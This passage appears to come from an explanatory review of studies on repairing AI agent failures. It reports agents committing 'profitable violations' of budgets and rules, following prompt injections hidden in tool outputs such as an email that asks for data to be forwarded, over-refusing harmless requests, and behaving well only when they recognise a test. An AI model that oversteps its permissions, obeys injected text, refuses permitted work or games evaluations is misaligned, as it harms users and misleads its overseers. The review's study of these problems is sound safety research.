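Changing only the description of a task could also make a large difference. Shen presented the same release tasks, with identical hidden rules and calculations, as warehouse operations, financial settlement, manufacturing quality and public services. The agent with the penalty completed 87.5% of the warehouse runs without a violation, but only 45.8% of the public-service runs.

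The last row of the table is the hardest test, because the agents had practised publishing honest evidence and now had to stay within a budget. The agent trained on task reward committed profitable violations in 28 of 62 runs (45.2%), and the agent trained with the penalty did so in 17 (27.4%). These two agents were trained separately, and the starting model committed profitable violations in 20 runs (32.3%). Compared with the starting model, the safety training prevented profitable violations in three runs but did not reduce violations overall, since the starting model and the agent trained with the penalty each broke a rule in 39 runs.

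On Validation itself, the agent with the penalty had no violations in 48 runs under tight permission. Its safe behaviour therefore barely carried over from the tasks it had practised to a different kind of task, although it avoided the harm that ordinary task training did. It also remained useful. With a wide budget, its work scored 0.646, compared with 0.572 for the agent trained on task reward and 0.632 for the starting model.

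Each comparison uses one trained copy of each agent, so the results don't show how much performance would vary between training runs. The model is also small, and the instructions state every rule, whereas people delegating work often leave some rules unstated.

Repairs made in chat can also fail to carry over to tasks where the agent acts. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025), Anthropic reported that safety training on chat conversations left problems in agentic tasks. Testing the repaired agent only in chat would have missed them.

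### Training on corrected failures

*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) starts from an agent's own failures, as the Mario and driving repairs did. Its method, FATE, uses two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, the user's request is legitimate, but a tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful.

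For example, a user asks an agent to copy a flight's arrival time from an email into a travel note. The email ends with an instruction to forward the note to an outside address, and the agent prepares to do so. After a good repair, the agent reads the arrival time, updates the note and sends nothing. Refusing the whole task would also stop the attack, but it would not help the user. Refusing harmless requests in this way is called *over-refusal*.

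After each failure, the same model receives the task, its failed run and feedback on what went wrong, and proposes eight corrected runs. A checking program repeats the task from the same starting point with each proposal and scores it for security, usefulness, avoiding needless refusal and valid use of tools. It discards proposals below a minimum on the last three scores. It also discards any proposal that another one matches on every score and beats on at least one. From the rest, it prefers high values of

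$$r = \sum_m w_m z_m - \lambda \max_m w_m (1 - z_m),$$

where $z_m$ is the score on objective $m$, from 0 to 1, and $w_m$ is its weight. The second term penalises the worst weighted shortfall, so that one excellent score can't easily hide a very poor one. The model first imitates the chosen runs and then continues with reinforcement learning on the same combined score. The whole procedure runs twice.

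The published formulas set no minimum for security. Even if all eight proposals are unsafe, one that is useful and valid can still become a training example. A developer repairing a safety fault could add security as a fourth minimum, but some failures would then have no training example.

Yin and colleagues trained on one part of each benchmark and tested on another. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights.

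| Training | Followed the attacker | Completed the user's task under attack | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% |
| Longer ordinary training | 78.1% | 15.4% | 67.2% |
| Imitation of the failed runs | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% |
| Repairs chosen for security alone | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| Repairs from a stronger model | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |

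The repaired model resisted attacks more often and completed more of the users' tasks. On requests without an attack, its success rate rose from 74.2% to 83.6%, and needless refusals fell from 10.4% to 8.2%. Four other models of similar size improved by comparable amounts. Still, the repaired model followed the attacker's instructions in more than half of the AgentDojo tests, which would be unacceptable for an agent with access to someone's email.

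In the row for security alone, choosing repairs only by their security led to over-refusal. The model was almost as safe as with the full method, but it completed about eleven percentage points fewer of the users' tasks. Giving more weight to security lowered the attack success rate from 54.0% to 52.6% and task completion from 39.2% to 33.4%, while giving more weight to usefulness raised them to 57.8% and 43.8%. A developer who reports only the safety figure can therefore improve it by making the agent less useful.

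According to the paper's abstract, FATE reduced successful attacks by 33.5% and harmful compliance by 82.6% "compared with strong baselines", but these are relative reductions from the unrepaired model. A simple filter on the agent's tools, with no retraining, cut the attack success rate to 55.2%, only about one percentage point higher than with FATE, though the agent then completed 31.2% of the tasks.

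Some of the supporting results need caution. The paper gives the same four results for training without any checking as for training with a quarter of the usual checking, although these are different experiments. It also presents a third benchmark, ATBench, as evidence of wider generalisation. On ATBench, the repaired model correctly judged 77.8% of other agents' recorded runs as safe or unsafe. But the comparison omits the model before repair, and recognising a mistake in another agent's run is different from avoiding it. The evidence for safer behaviour therefore covers only new tasks from the two benchmarks that supplied the training failures. Yin and colleagues don't report how the final model does on the failures it trained on, so we can't tell how much of the repair was lost on new tasks.

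### When the agent can recognise a test

A simulated car's policy receives positions and speeds, which contain few signs that the traffic is artificial. A language model reads names, dates, file contents and instructions, any of which can reveal that a task is a test. An agent could then follow the rules in tests and break them elsewhere, even without a plan to deceive anyone. If every training task with a penalty looks like a laboratory exercise, training rewards compliance only in tasks that look like one.

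Suppose an agent breaks a rule in a share $d$ of the tasks it treats as real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share $q$ of the tests, the developers measure a violation rate of

$$(1-q)\,d.$$

With $d = 40\%$ and $q = 90\%$, the measured rate is 4%. If the rate was 40% before the repair, the repair would seem to have removed nine tenths of the violations, even though the agent would behave as before in use. Larger test sets would only make the 4% estimate more precise. Testing on held-out failures doesn't solve the problem either, because a task that is new to the agent can still look like a test.

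Apollo Research and OpenAI encountered this problem in a September 2025 study of training models against covert behaviour. The problem limits what any measured improvement can show, even on tasks far from the training data.

Developers can estimate how much recognising a test changes an agent's behaviour by running the same task with the same permissions in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. If the agent breaks more rules in the second version, the ordinary test score is too favourable. Equal rates don't rule out the problem, because the agent may have recognised both versions as tests. Tasks copied from real work, with the irrelevant details left in, are harder to recognise as tests.

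Shen's four settings for the release tasks resemble such a comparison because they differ only in their descriptions and tool names. But Shen didn't vary how artificial the settings looked, so the differences between them can't show whether the agent recognised a test. Neither Shen nor Yin and colleagues report checking this separately.

### Lessons written down as text

Developers can also leave a model's weights unchanged, as *OopsieRecover* did with a robot, and store the lessons as text or in small added modules.

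*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests three systems that store lessons as text. One keeps a collection of memories, another edits a document of skills, and the third writes guidance into the program that surrounds the model. The tasks include household chores in a text game, customer service, web navigation and online shopping.

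To see what agents can learn from failure alone, the team chose tasks that each model had failed three times. The agent worked through them in order and wrote lessons only from its failed runs, without being given a verdict or the correct answer. After each update, it retried the failed task. At intervals, the team froze the lessons and tested the agent on a separate set of tasks.

The lessons fixed some of the original failures, but scores on held-out tasks mostly stayed level or fell. In one web test, a four-billion-parameter model fixed a few of its earlier failures, but its success rate on new tasks fell from 25.9% to 7.4%, which is a drop from seven successes to two because the test has only 27 tasks. Extending the household training to 800 tasks didn't produce lasting gains. Exceptions included a shopping agent with a skills document, whose average score rose from 21.6 to 32.2 out of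 100.

Many of the lessons were wrong. In one household task, the agent had to examine a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and spent the remaining steps looking for the lamp. In its lesson, the agent described the exhaustive search as a success. Human reviewers found that 25% to 53% of the updates gave the wrong cause, depending on the system and the tasks. Other lessons left out a necessary condition. For example, "Go back before a new search" became an instruction to always go back from a page of results.

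To test whether incorrect lessons explained the poor transfer, the team kept only the lessons that people had checked and found correct. This modestly improved recovery of the original failures in all five settings, but in four of them the final held-out score was still no better than with no lessons. The correct lessons were often specific to the steps and conditions of the original task.

Agents that learned from successful runs did better on new tasks. Revealing the official verdicts on failed runs, or letting the agent investigate a failure further, helped less. A successful run shows a complete sequence of actions that works, while a failed run may show only one action to avoid. However, the successful runs came from tasks the model could already solve three times out of three, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better outcomes from the effect of easier tasks.

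### Small adapters for single failures

In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) store each lesson in a low-rank adapter, a small removable module like the one R2SE added to a driving network. When the agent fails, it reviews the run and writes as many as 24 short examples of what to do instead. Training the adapter on these examples takes about a minute and a half and changes none of the model's original weights. For the 27-billion-weight model in the main experiments, one adapter takes up 85 megabytes.

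The original model always makes the first attempt at a task. If that fails, a program compares the task's description with those of earlier tasks and loads the adapter from the most similar one. If the second attempt fails too, the program removes the adapter and the original model tries once more.

In the main test of transfer, Kansal and colleagues trained 28 adapters on easy research questions from the GAIA benchmark and used them, without further training, on 86 harder ones. Accuracy rose from 40.7% to 51.2%, or nine more correct answers. The unchanged model reached 43% when given two attempts, so a second try alone accounts for about two of the nine. The full procedure allows a third attempt, which this comparison doesn't cover.

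In another test, three adapters from business-operations tasks helped the agent with related workflow tasks. The agent solved 18 of 24 tasks on the first attempt, then used the adapters to solve three of the remaining six, raising its success rate from 75.0% to 87.5%. Three tasks are too few to rule out luck, and the paper gives no result for retrying those six without the adapters.

Repairs stored in adapters were often unreliable even on familiar tasks. The team retested 185 earlier failures on three occasions, allowing two attempts each time. With adapters, the agent succeeded on all three occasions for only 18.9% of the failures, though this was almost twice the unchanged model's 9.7%.

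### Why did the adapters transfer better?

The two studies differ in how they apply a lesson. Zhao and colleagues make their stored lessons available from the first step of each new task, where bad advice can spoil work that the model would have done correctly. Kansal and colleagues load an adapter only after a failure. If the original model solves a share $b$ of the tasks and the later attempts rescue a share $r$ of the rest, the final success rate is

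$$b + (1-b)\,r,$$

which can't be lower than $b$ as long as the program detects failures correctly. In the GAIA test, the original model solved 35 of the 86 questions and later attempts rescued nine of the other 51. If the adapters had been active from the start and had spoiled nine of the 35, or 26%, the gain would have disappeared. The procedure doesn't measure such regressions, because it never uses an adapter on a task that the model has just solved.

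An adapter could spoil correct work, since Kansal and colleagues found that a mismatched one made the agent worse than the original model. Their careful selection of adapters may therefore matter as much as the adapters themselves.

Kansal and colleagues also told their agents when they had failed, while Zhao and colleagues didn't in their main experiments. Telling the text-based systems helped them only a little, so this probably explains at most part of the difference in results. The text-based study also used harder failures, because it included only tasks that the model had failed three times, while the adapter study required one failure.

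Storing lessons in weights may help too. When Kansal and colleagues gave an agent the same kind of reflection either as text or through an adapter, its success rate on GAIA tasks was 10.3 percentage points higher with the adapter. But the agent was retrying tasks it had failed, so this doesn't show that adapters transfer better to unseen tasks. A direct comparison would test text and adapters with the same failures, verdicts and number of attempts, and apply both from the first step.

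Both studies measure task success, not safety. A research agent that gives a wrong answer can load an adapter and try again, but an agent can't take back a confidential file it has emailed. A safety repair therefore has to be active on the first attempt, so it can also make the agent worse at ordinary tasks.

Success is also a poor guide to which lessons are safe to keep. In Shen's API tasks, an agent that exceeded its limit did more useful work than one that obeyed it. A system that saves whatever lessons raise the success rate could save "use the second account when the first runs out" and apply it to every similar task.
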